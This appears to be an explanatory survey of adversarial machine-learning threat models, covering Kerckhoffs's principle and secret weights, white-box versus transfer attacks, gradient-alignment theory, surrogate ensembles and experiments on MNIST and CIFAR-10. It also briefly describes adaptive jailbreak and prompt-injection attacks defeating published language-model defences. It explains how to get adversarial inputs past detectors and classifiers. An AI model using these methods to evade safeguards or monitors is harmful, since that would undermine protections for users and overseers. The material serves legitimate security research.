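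Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to threat models, and consider it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret even where the attacker has no access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extends the principle to language models. It tests defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The attacker is assumed to know how the defence works and to have plenty of computing power. Access to the model is a separate assumption, so an attacker can know the defence's design without having the model's weights. Such adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%.

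*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes choosing a threat model as partly choosing who moves first, and points out that in a white-box scenario the defender does. A company releases a model, and attackers then have months to study it. Testing the model on a fixed list of old attacks reverses this order, because the defender already knows the attacks when designing the defence.

### Why the weights make a poor key

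Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. If a model's weights could serve as the key, the principle would justify testing against an attacker who knows the architecture, the training method and the defence, but not against one who also has the weights.

Carlini and colleagues say that a legitimate secret should generally meet two conditions: the defender can easily replace it if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system can't extract any information about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the one they received.

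Weights are hard to keep secret and hard to replace. Replacing them means training the model again, which is expensive for a large model. Attackers can also learn about them through queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes how attackers can query a language model that is available only over the internet and train their own model on its answers. The copy will have different weights but may still be a useful surrogate. Retraining also protects the defender less than changing a cryptographic key would. An old key reveals nothing about a new, randomly chosen one, but stolen weights are still somewhat useful to an attacker after retraining, because two models trained on the same data for the same task are likely to share some weaknesses.

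Some researchers have tried to give machine learning a proper key:

- *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence in which the attacker knows the architecture and the data and can see the outputs, but lacks a secret block. It does not address the full white-box case.
- In *The Taboo Trap*, the key selects the functions that a detector applies to the network's internal activity. A vendor could use different keys for its mass-market and industrial products, so that attacks developed on one would fail on the other.
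- *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before classification. To change the key, the defender has to retrain the model.

The block-wise defence also assumes that the attacker never sees the model's outputs under the correct key. This avoids the condition about queries, since anyone who can use the protected service will see those outputs.

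A good cipher also takes more computation to break than anyone can perform, whereas Nasr and colleagues note that breaking one of these defences may take only a few days on a graphics processor. They would not call a defence computationally secure if a cluster of processors could break it in 24 hours.

### What the attacker has to know

The classifier's weights are only part of a deployed system. An image filter, for instance, might compress each upload, run several classifiers, take a vote, and block anything a separate detector scores as too unusual. The attacker's best case includes knowing all of these parts.

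| Part of the system | What can go wrong for an attacker who doesn't know it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the classifier | The attacker has to guess which changes raise the loss |
| Preprocessing, such as resizing or compression | The change may disappear before the image reaches the classifier |
| Detector | An image that fools the classifier may set off the alarm |
| Detection threshold | The attacker may trigger the alarm, or waste some of the change on staying too far below it |
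| Decision rule, such as a majority vote | The attacker may fool one classifier and lose the vote |

Let T be the preprocessing, f the classifier's final decision, D the detector's score and τ its threshold. The attacker needs an image x′ within the budget for which f(T(x′)) differs from the true label y and D(x′) < τ. An attacker who has only the classifier's gradient raises the classifier's loss without accounting for T or D, so the resulting image may fail either condition.

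*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes tests of ADA, a detector protecting a classifier of small colour photographs. An attack succeeded only if it fooled the classifier and the detector missed it. Attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector succeeded at most about 13% of the time, while those who knew both reached about 25%. In both cases, medium-sized changes worked best, because larger ones fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect. Testing only attackers who didn't know the detector would therefore have understated the highest measured success rate by about half.

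Yu, Yu and Li (*AuxBlocks*, 2019) tested a defence that adds several small classifiers to a network and takes a vote. On the same kind of photographs, a PGD attack cut an undefended network's accuracy to 12.3%. The defended network kept 74.4% accuracy when the attacker knew only the original network, but about 54.6% when the attacker also knew about the added classifiers. Even the lower figure probably overstates the defence's strength, because the PGD attack they describe took only five steps. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on such images, with the same limit on how much the image can change, can need 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge.

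Papers often call both attackers in such a comparison white-box, and Yu and colleagues distinguish a "static" white-box attacker from an "adaptive" one. NIST's stricter definition of the white-box case includes knowledge of any protective measures, and NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had done so in an earlier paper to show that some defences failed even against this weak opponent, and both now regret not making that purpose explicit. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to attack the full defence from end to end. They also ask developers to release a single command that runs the whole defence on an input, so that others can test the same system.

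### Objections to the assumption

Miller and colleagues consider a fully informed attacker unrealistic in many settings. They argue that if a company keeps its defence private, an attacker could learn everything about the classifier and the detector only from a well-placed insider. A detector can't reasonably be expected to stop an insider, and organisations have other protections, such as limiting who knows what and monitoring staff with sensitive access. They would therefore test the white-box attack against a defence that includes those protections.

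Testing a model together with the protections around it is a reasonable way to judge the security of a whole organisation. But testing the model alone shows how much damage would follow if the other protections failed, which a combined test could hide. Evaluators who assume full knowledge aren't predicting that an attacker will get it, though insiders are a recognised threat. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), on the security of fully open language models, includes among its adversaries someone inside the developer with privileged access to the data, training code or weights.

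Miller and colleagues also find it more plausible that an attacker knows the classifier than the detector. Attackers can query a classifier or train a surrogate for it, but they may have no way to query the detector, and nobody had shown that attacks designed around a surrogate detector work against the real one. They suggest testing an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. They acknowledge that the system must then avoid answering "don't know" when it detects an attack, because that answer would let the attacker query the detector. This is hard in practice, because when a filter blocks an image, the uploader can usually see that it never appeared. On ADA's figures, keeping the detector secret only halved the attacker's success rate.

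Even an insider cannot know a random choice before the system makes it. Miller and colleagues describe a system that picks one of several defences at random for each input. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep this kind of secret. Their white-box attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome, and can look for an example that works against most of the possible choices. An image that beats two of three equally likely defences succeeds two times in three. With three independent attempts, the attacker succeeds at least once 96% of the time. Miller and colleagues agree that repeated attempts help, but note that they take more work. How well randomised defences work has to be tested by experiment.

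Another complaint is that the test is unfair, because the attacker knows everything, including the detector's threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attack. Miller and colleagues suspect that no defence could detect nearly all attacks under these conditions without too many false alarms. They may be right, but evaluators can assume a fully informed attacker without demanding a perfect score. Without a detector, the attacks on ADA's classifier would have succeeded nearly every time, so the white-box test established an improvement by showing that the rate fell to 25%. A detector may also help by forcing the attacker to do more computation, which matters more to a spammer who has to alter millions of messages than to someone who needs to get a single image past a filter.

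*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* challenges this assumption most directly. It calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because companies guard their weights closely, and notes that query limits can hold off query attacks. It therefore considers transfer attacks the most realistic threat of the three. If so, a defence that stops only transfer attacks might still be worth having.

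The same paper also tests whether a defender benefits from keeping its choice of model secret. The defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and one trained or adapted to resist attacks, and the attacker chooses between an ordinary surrogate and a defended one. Attackers generally did better when their choice matched the defender's. With one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a defender who announced a defended model faced a defended surrogate, and its model misclassified 36.41% of the images. A defender who kept the choice secret, and used an ordinary model about a fifth of the time so the attacker couldn't predict it, could expect 36.07%. Across nine attacks and two image collections, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

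Secrecy therefore helped, but only slightly. The only thing hidden from the attacker in this experiment was whether the model was defended, and hiding more might help more. This result is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, under which defenders can keep their designs private as long as their security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

Ge and colleagues regard protection against white-box attacks as the ultimate goal, but they think resisting a translucent-box attacker, who lacks only the final weights, is valuable and helps research progress until someone achieves that goal. They want evaluators to report results against both attackers. A developer who claims only translucent-box protection should say so, because a customer whose weights later leak would otherwise misjudge the risk. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone who claims to have broken a defence must stay within the threat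 model its developers stated.

The white-box assumption makes no sense for some threats. Someone who copies a language model by training on its answers does so because they don't have the weights. Libon and colleagues therefore describe such attackers by how many queries they can make, how much data they have and how they can interact with the service. In a case study, they found that whether a defence counted as effective depended on these assumptions.

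### When the attacker really has the weights

Some real attackers have white-box access. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and compute its gradients. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can also compute its gradients. If a company builds a product around a published model, an attacker can get the model's weights but may still have to discover the filters and rules the company has added.

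Software that runs on customers' devices is also exposed, as Kerckhoffs's phrase about enemy capture suggests. Drebin's designers meant it to run directly on the phone. Demontis and colleagues thought an attacker was unlikely to learn Drebin's weights, but with a copy on every phone, a skilled attacker could try to reverse-engineer it.

Developers who test their own models always have the weights, and it makes sense to use them even if they expect only black-box attacks. White-box attacks take less computation because they don't have to estimate the gradient through queries. Developers may also want to find rare failures that no attacker is looking for. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A search that follows the gradient towards failure is much more likely to find it.

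## The theory of transfer: what a surrogate's gradient is worth

A transfer attacker also follows a gradient to increase the loss, but uses the surrogate's gradient instead of the victim's. How much the victim's loss rises depends on how closely the two gradients agree. For small changes to the input, a short calculation gives the increase.

### The value of a borrowed gradient

Let g be the victim's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's, both at the original image. If the victim's loss is roughly linear near that image, adding a change δ to the image raises the loss by about δ·g, the sum of each entry of δ times the matching entry of g. The attacker doesn't know g, so they choose the δ that maximises δ·ĝ.

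Suppose first that the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to ε. The best change against the surrogate points along ĝ and uses the whole budget, so δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. The victim's loss then rises by

ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along g itself and gain ε‖g‖₂. The transfer attacker therefore keeps a share cos θ of the white-box gain. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and used it to explain why earlier experiments had found that the cosine predicts transfer. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

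If the budget instead limits the change to each input value, the attacker takes one step using the sign of the surrogate's gradient, δ = ε·sign(ĝ). This raises the victim's loss by ε(g·sign(ĝ)), compared with ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) for the white-box attacker. Each input value adds ε|gᵢ| if the signs of gᵢ and ĝᵢ agree and subtracts it if they differ. If the values with the wrong sign account for a share w of |g₁| + … + |gₙ|, the transfer attacker gets 1 − 2w of the white-box attacker's gain.

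For example, take a model with four inputs and a budget of ε = 0.1 per input:

| Input | Victim's gradient | Surrogate's gradient | White-box gain | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The surrogate has two of the four signs wrong, but the attacker still keeps 54% of the white-box gain because the wrong signs fall on inputs that have little effect on the victim. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.1, the white-box gain is 0.38 and the transfer gain is 0.27. The share kept equals the cosine between the two gradients, 6.75/(3.77 × 2.5), or about 0.72. This is higher than 54% because under a Euclidean limit the attacker changes each input in proportion to its gradient entry, and the surrogate's wrong entries are among its smaller ones.

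If the limit were on the sum of all the changes, the attacker would put the entire allowed change into the input with the largest gradient entry. That is input 1 for both models, so the transfer attacker would do as well as one with full gradient access. This is why a surrogate did so well against the linear PDF classifier of 2013, where the attacker only had to rank the top few keywords correctly.

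A surrogate with a low cosine can still be far more useful to an attacker than a random change. With 784 inputs, a random change typically moves the loss only about 1/28 as far as a white-box attack. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 moves it a fifth as far, which is more than five times the effect of a random change. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a surrogate with the same cosine moves the loss nearly 80 times as far as a random change. If the cosine is negative, the change would lower the victim's loss, which is worse for the attacker than making no change.

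A surrogate that keeps 20% of the white-box attacker's gain in loss may succeed more or less than 20% as often, depending on how far the full gain exceeds what an error requires. Suppose the victim errs once its loss has risen by 1. If the white-box attacker could raise the loss by 5 within the budget, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 is just good enough, but if the white-box attacker could raise it by only 1.1, the surrogate needs a cosine of at least 0.91. Under the linear approximation, a transfer attacker can make up for poor alignment by raising the budget from ε to ε/cos θ. An attacker who can't query the victim should therefore use the whole budget, even after the surrogate has erred, and Demontis and colleagues designed their attacks this way.

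### Three factors in transfer

Two of the factors that Demontis and colleagues identify come from the formula ε‖g‖₂ cos θ. The size of the victim's gradient, S = ‖g‖₂ for a Euclidean budget, sets how much any attacker can gain, and R = cos θ is the gradient alignment.

They add a third because real attacks take many steps. The attacker climbs to a local maximum of the surrogate's loss, and that maximum may exist only because of the particular examples in the surrogate's training set. A victim trained on other examples would then have no maximum in the same place. To measure this risk, they imagine retraining the surrogate on many samples from the same source and computing the variance of its loss at a given point:

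V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²,

where ℓ is the loss at that point and E is the average over the training sets. A high V means that the surrogate's loss depends heavily on which sample it happened to see.

Demontis and colleagues tested the three measures on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained victims on 5,900 images and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, sent the victims no queries, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared a simple and a complex version of each of several types of classifier, including linear support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and small neural networks. The two versions usually differed in regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the weights small.

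The simple versions had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. With a Euclidean budget of ε = 1, a white-box attack raised the error rate to 96% for the weakly regularised linear SVM, but only to 19% for the strongly regularised one. Gradient size indicates vulnerability only within a family of classifiers. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable.

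For each pair of surrogate and victim, they also divided the victim's error under the transfer attack by its error under the white-box attack. This ratio correlated with the gradient alignment at 0.91. The alignment also correlated at 0.99 with the similarity between the two attackers' changes, but that is a weaker test, because for a linear classifier both changes follow the gradients.

The two SVMs show how gradient size and alignment combine. Attacks computed on the strongly regularised SVM raised the weakly regularised one's error to 28%, while attacks in the opposite direction raised the error to only 5%. Alignment can't explain the gap, because the cosine between the gradients is 0.32 to 0.35 and differs between the two directions only through the training samples. As a share of each victim's white-box error, the two results are similar, at 29% and 26%, so most of the difference comes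 from the size of the victim's gradient.

Gradient alignment was lowest between complex models. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs, trained with the same settings on separate images, had gradients with a cosine of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised SVMs. Attacks crafted on one weakly regularised SVM raised the other's error to 9% at ε = 1, 27% at ε = 2 and 83% at ε = 5, while the white-box attack raised it to at least 96% at all three values of ε.

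Strongly regularised models were also better surrogates. At ε = 2, attacks from the strongly regularised SVM produced an average error of 69% across all victims, compared with 22% from the weakly regularised one. When the strongly regularised SVM was trained on a fifth of the data, the average was still 64%. Against the weakly regularised neural network, it was a slightly better surrogate than another network of the same design, producing an error of 68% compared with 60%. Demontis and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the lower variability of simple models. However, simple surrogates are themselves harder to fool, so the attacker has to make a larger change to the input. In one of their examples, a digit needed a change of length 1.7 to evade the strongly regularised SVM and 0.45 to evade the weakly regularised one.

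They repeated the experiment on Drebin, an Android malware detector, letting the attacker add up to 30 features to each app. The main findings held, but the correlation between alignment and relative success fell to 0.69. The cosine equals the share of the gain exactly only for Euclidean budgets, which may explain some of the drop.

Random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees, fall outside the theory because they have no useful input gradient. Attacks from most surrogates still raised the forests' error on the digits to around 50% at ε = 1. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that labelled an image "8" if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A Euclidean attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold on every path through a tree. On Drebin, where the attacker could add only a few features,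 the forests were much more robust.

### Why separately trained models agree

The formulas give the value of alignment but not its source. In 784 dimensions, two unrelated gradients would have a cosine near 0, but the gradients of even the worst-aligned pair of classifiers in the digit experiment had a cosine of about 0.12.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who devised the one-step attack, proposed that the models learn similar weights. A linear classifier's input gradient is a multiple of its weights. Two linear classifiers trained on different samples from one source both approximate the same ideal classifier, so their weights should be similar. If neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, their gradients should agree for the same reason. The cosine of 0.88 between the two strongly regularised SVMs fits this account.

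The weakly regularised pair of SVMs fits this account less well. Each misclassified only about 3% of unaltered digits, yet their cosine was 0.14. Two models can generalise well and agree on nearly every ordinary input while having quite different weights. The account also explains little about networks with different architectures, whose weights can't be compared one by one. It applies to them only if both resemble the same linear classifier, which becomes less plausible the more nonlinear they are.

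In 2019, Andrew Ilyas, Aleksander Mądry and others argued that attacks transfer because of the data models are trained on. Images contain many patterns, such as faint textures that people don't notice, that predict the correct label but that a small change can erase or reverse. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, so models with different architectures pick up many of the same fragile patterns. An attacker who reverses these patterns for one model also reverses them for the others.

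The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" came from a training set that looked mislabelled to people. The researchers altered each image slightly so that a model took it for another class, and then labelled it as that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

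This explains transfer between architectures, but it doesn't predict how much to expect, because two models may rely on different fragile patterns or weigh the same ones differently. Some adversarial examples may also exploit a quirk of one model, and there is no reason to expect those to transfer. An attack can also succeed through a weakness in the target that the surrogates lack. This happened with the random forests, whose trees had set their thresholds very close to zero.

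### Bounds on the probability of transfer

The first-order formula applies to one small step on one image. *TRS* ("transferability reduced smooth", 2021) tries to bound the probability of transfer over a distribution of images. It counts a targeted attack as transferring if the surrogate F and the victim G both classify the original image correctly and give the altered version the attacker's chosen label.

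The bounds assume that both models are β-smooth, meaning that if an input moves by a distance r, the gradient of the loss changes by at most βr. A linear loss has β = 0. If an attack with Euclidean budget ε succeeds on the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α, the lower bound is

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_G + ε)]·√(2 − 2S_min).

Here η_F and η_G are the two models' error rates on ordinary inputs, and S_min is the lowest cosine between their gradients at any input. The terms c_F and c_G measure how far the loss for the target label has to fall relative to the size of the gradient, and include βε²/2 to allow for curvature. The square root is the distance between two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is S_min, so it is zero when the gradients always point the same way and 1.41 when they are at right angles.

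The lower bound describes how transfer should depend on alignment, but it does not guarantee any transfer. If the surrogate and the victim are the same model, every attack that works on one works on the other. In that case c_F is at least as large as c_G, because c_F is a maximum and c_G a minimum of nearly the same quantity. As long as c_G + ε is positive, the first fraction is then at least 1 − α, so the bound is zero or negative even though every attack transfers.

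The upper bound also assumes that neither model's gradient is ever longer than B:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G)/[ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²].

The ξ terms are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, S_max is the highest cosine between their gradients at any input, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the target label on an unaltered input. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. An attacker who needs to fool both models does best to aim halfway between their gradients, but this direction becomes less effective against each model as the angle widens.

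Suppose ℓ_min = 3, εB = 1, βε² = 0.5 and the average losses add up to 0.2. The bound is 40% if the gradients can agree perfectly and 25% if they are always at right angles. For smoother models with βε² = 0.1, the bound with gradients at right angles is 17%. Alignment at the original image matters less for rough models, because their gradients can change completely within the budget. *TRS* points out that two rough models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have nearly the same decision boundaries.

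The paper used this idea to train groups of models with few shared weaknesses. On small colour photographs, a group trained only to have dissimilar gradients had 0% robust accuracy against a PGD attack, while a group also trained to be smooth kept 50.5%. This result supports the claim that dissimilar gradients aren't enough, but it is weaker evidence about transfer itself, because training for smoothness also makes each model harder to attack on its own.

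Making a surrogate smoother can also reduce its alignment with the victim. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied surrogates trained on adversarial examples. Training with a small perturbation budget made better surrogates than ordinary training, but as the budget grew, the benefit shrank and then reversed. The surrogates became steadily smoother, while their gradients agreed less with the victim's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversarial examples shift the training data away from the natural images the victim was trained on. Four common ways of modifying training data, such as blending two images, also reduced alignment and made worse surrogates. These results qualify Demontis and colleagues' advice to regularise the surrogate strongly, since a smoother surrogate is better only if its gradient stays aligned with the victim's.

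### Flat maxima and unknown victims

Later bounds start from the adversarial example instead of the gradients. Suppose one altered image raises the surrogate's loss to 10, but the loss falls to 2 if any pixel values shift slightly. Another raises the loss to 7, and it stays above 6 throughout the surrounding region. If the victim's loss has roughly the same shape but is slightly shifted, the second image is the safer choice for the attacker, but an attack that only maximizes the surrogate's loss would produce the first.

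Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, turn this intuition into a bound. They measure how badly an attack fails, so the attacker wants a low number, and the "flat minima" of this measure on the surrogates are flat maxima of the surrogates' loss. The attacker draws K surrogates independently from one distribution of models, and the victim comes from another. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of surrogates, the average failure R_T over possible victims satisfies

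R_T(x′) ≤ max R_K(x′ + e) + D/c₁ + c₂r + q(K).

The maximum is over all shifts e of Euclidean length at most ρ, and R_K is the average failure over the K surrogates. This first term is therefore low only if the attack works on the surrogates and keeps working when the image shifts a little. D measures how differently the two distributions of models respond to adversarial examples. In the simplest version, it is the largest gap between the average failure on victims and on surrogates, over all examples that work well enough on the surrogates. The number r sets how well they must work. The constants c₁ and c₂ must satisfy a technical condition. The last term, q(K), accounts for testing only K surrogates.

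This bound applies to the average victim, so a particular victim may resist far better. The term q(K) also makes the bound very loose for images. It is roughly √(d·ln(1 + γ²/ρ²)/(4K)), where d is the number of input values and γ is the perturbation budget. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with ρ equal to γ and 40 surrogates, the term is about 26, while the failure measure in the simplest version ranges from 0 to 1. The attacker would need more than 26,000 surrogates to bring the term below 1. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities the attacker should reduce.

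*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound with a similar structure. The average adversarial loss on the victim near x′ is at most the surrogate's loss at x′, plus a term for how sharply the surrogate's loss and gradient vary nearby, plus the largest difference between the two models' losses in that region. The last term is the source of most of the difficulty, because if the attacker knew that the victim's loss never differed much from the surrogate's, it would follow almost immediately that the transfer attack succeeds.

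An outsider can measure only some of the quantities in these bounds:

| Quantity | Can someone without the victim measure it? |
|---|---|
| Success of the attack on the surrogate | Yes |
| Flatness of the surrogate's loss near the altered image | Approximately, by searching nearby points |
| Variability of the surrogate's loss | Yes, by retraining on new samples |
| Victim's error rate or average loss on ordinary inputs | Only through queries with labelled data |
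| Size of the victim's gradient, and gradient alignment | Not without queries |
| Lowest or highest alignment at any input, and smoothness everywhere | No, and even the victim's owner could only estimate them |
| Gap between the surrogates and the possible victims | No |

Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't measure alignment directly in a black-box setting, and Zheng and colleagues call the terms that involve the victim intractable. The attacker can measure the alignment among several surrogates and hope that the victim resembles them, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

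An attacker who can query the victim for scores can estimate the alignment, cos θ, at one image with about 52 queries, far fewer than it takes to recover the gradient. After one query at the image itself, a second query along the surrogate's gradient gives the slope of the victim's loss in that direction. This slope is ‖g‖₂ cos θ, the transfer gain per unit of budget. To get cos θ from it, the attacker also needs ‖g‖₂. The squared slope along a random direction averages ‖g‖₂²/d, so 50 random directions typically give ‖g‖₂ to within about 10%.

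### Why several surrogates work better than one

Suppose the attacker in the four-number example finds another surrogate, with the gradient (1, −2, −0.5, 1). By itself, it is worse than the original surrogate. It yields a gain of only 0.25 because it has the wrong sign on input 3, which has a large effect on the victim. But the average of the two surrogates' gradients is (1.5, −0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has all four signs right, so attacking both together yields the full white-box gain of 0.65.

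The numbers in this example are convenient, but the reason is general. Each surrogate's gradient has a part that it shares with other models and a part that is peculiar to it. Averaging preserves the shared part, while the peculiar parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Suppose that all the gradients have the same length and that every pair of models, including the victim, has a cosine of c. The cosine between the victim's gradient and the average of K surrogates' gradients is then

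c√K/√(1 + (K − 1)c).

With c = 0.25, a transfer attacker gets 0.25 of the white-box gain with one surrogate, 0.38 with four and 0.46 with sixteen. Even unlimited surrogates would give only √c = 0.5 of the gain, because part of the victim's gradient is specific to the victim and surrogates can't reveal it.

Averaging the gradients of similar surrogates helps much less. If the surrogates' gradients have a cosine of 0.81 with one another but only 0.25 with the victim's, averaging four of them raises the cosine with the victim's gradient to 0.27, and adding more surrogates can't raise it above 0.28. The surrogates' gradients share components that the victim's lacks, and averaging doesn't remove them.

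Zheng and colleagues therefore choose surrogates for variety. They use two types of architecture, convolutional networks and a family that includes transformers, and give each type both standard and adversarial training. They save several versions of the model during training for each of the four combinations. Resizing, shifting or blending the image before each gradient calculation on a single surrogate can also imitate a range of models and takes less computation, but Zheng and colleagues argue that the imitated models may have much the same weaknesses.

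Using varied surrogates makes the attack harder to compute, because a change that fools one surrogate may undo progress on another. Zheng and colleagues' attack takes one surrogate at a time, finds the small shift that would most weaken the attack on that model, and then adjusts the image so that the attack works despite the shift. This also saves memory, since the attacker doesn't need gradients from all the surrogates at once.

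Adding surrogates can even reduce transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that this could happen when they attacked a set of close variants of a surrogate that was already very good. They also cite a large study of attacks in realistic conditions, which concluded that the properties of surrogates interact so chaotically that attackers can find a good one only by trial and error.

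## Controlled experiments: how much is lost without the victim's weights

An experimenter with full access to both the surrogate and the victim can directly measure how much less effective an attack is when it uses the surrogate's gradients. They can attack the victim once with its own gradients and once with the surrogate's, then compare how many errors each attack causes.

### What makes a comparison fair

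Both attacks should target the same victim on the same images, with the same goal, perturbation budget, algorithm, and number of steps and restarts. Only the source of the gradients should change. If anything else differs, access to the weights may not be what caused the gap.

Comparing attacks with different numbers of steps can make access to the weights look like a disadvantage. One of Mądry and colleagues' undefended networks classified 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A single step along the network's own gradient cut its accuracy to 27.5%, while seven steps computed on an independently trained copy cut it to 6.6%. The extra steps explain the copy's advantage, since seven steps along the network's own gradients cut its accuracy to 1.2%.

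Victims also make mistakes when nobody attacks them, so it helps to measure the damage from their clean accuracy, which is their accuracy on unaltered images. The share of the white-box damage that a transfer attack achieves is

(clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer)/(clean accuracy − accuracy under the white-box attack).

For the undefended network this is 86.1/91.5, or 94%. Both attacks eliminated almost all of the network's correct answers, so that figure doesn't prove that the weights are nearly worthless. For a wider undefended network, the seven-step white-box attack left 4.1% accuracy and the attack transferred from the copy left 0.0%. An experiment can measure the value of the weights only if the transfer attack fails on a fair number of images, which requires a robust enough victim or a small enough budget.

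A matched comparison shows how much the victim's gradients help one particular algorithm. Real attackers would each choose a method that suits their access. A white-box attacker might add restarts, while a transfer attacker might combine several surrogates. To find out how much protection secret weights provide, an owner should therefore compare the best attack of each kind, even though the algorithms then differ.

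### The smallest changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported some of the earliest measurements of transfer between neural networks. They trained several small classifiers on MNIST digits and, for each image, searched for the smallest change that would make a given classifier err. One network had two hidden layers of 100 units and another had two of 200. Examples made on the 100-unit network always fooled it, as the search required, but fooled the 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time. Examples made on the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time.

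This comparison isn't matched by today's standards, because each image was changed as much as needed to fool its source network. The root-mean-square change per pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, was 0.058 for the 100-unit network and 0.065 for the 200-unit network. The changes made using the larger network were about 12% bigger, which may explain part of the difference between the two directions.

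Even the 6.6% rate was higher than random noise achieved. Noise of size 0.1, considerably larger than the adversarial changes, fooled neither network on any image, and noise of size 0.3 fooled them about 5% of the time.

The smallest possible changes transfer poorly because the search stops as soon as the source network misclassifies the image, leaving it just across that network's decision boundary. Suppose the source's boundary lies at a distance of 1 in the chosen direction and the victim's at 1.2. Moving the image by 1.01 fools only the source, while moving it by 1.3 fools both. The victim's boundary tends to be farther away because the search chose the direction that crosses the source's boundary soonest. The less the two models' gradients align, the farther the image has to move to fool the victim.

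An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues supports this. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and trained a third network on the other. For each network, they found the smallest changes to the test images that made it misclassify them, then enlarged every change to 0.1, about two-thirds larger than before.

| Source and victim | Smallest changes | Changes enlarged to 0.1 |
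|---|---|---|
| Same training images, different sizes | 6.25% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| No training images in common | 5.1% to 8.2% | 22% to 50% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The figures are the victims' error rates, which were already about 2% on unaltered digits. Noise barely raised them at either size. Making the changes modestly larger made the attack nearly certain to succeed between networks that shared their training data, and several times as effective between networks that didn't. Low transfer rates for the smallest changes are therefore a poor guide to the success of an attacker who can use the whole budget. The gap of about 50 percentage points or more between shared and separate data also shows how much a transfer attacker gains from having the victim's training set.

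### Everything except the weights

Mądry and colleagues gave every attack the same budget of 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Their main CIFAR-10 victim was a wide network they had adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples. It classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. They attacked it with its own gradients, and then with gradients from other networks they had trained separately.

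| Source of the gradients | Accuracy left after one step | Accuracy left after seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| A copy with the same design and adversarial training | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| A narrower network with the same adversarial training | 73.3% | 72.1% |
| A copy with the same design and ordinary training | 85.6% | 86.0% |

An attacker who builds the adversarially trained copy knows the architecture, the data and the defence, but not the weights. With seven steps, this attacker lowers the victim's accuracy by 23.1 percentage points, which is 62% of the 37.3-point drop caused by the white-box attacker. Access to the weights accounts for the remaining 14.2 points.

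Knowing about the defence increased the damage more than having the weights did. The ordinary copy had the right architecture and the right data, but its attack did only 1.3 points of damage, about 3% of the white-box figure. An attacker who learns that the victim is adversarially trained, and trains the surrogate in the same way, does another 21.8 points of damage, which brings the total to 62% of the white-box figure. If the attacker guesses the defence correctly but builds too narrow a network, the total is 41% of that figure.

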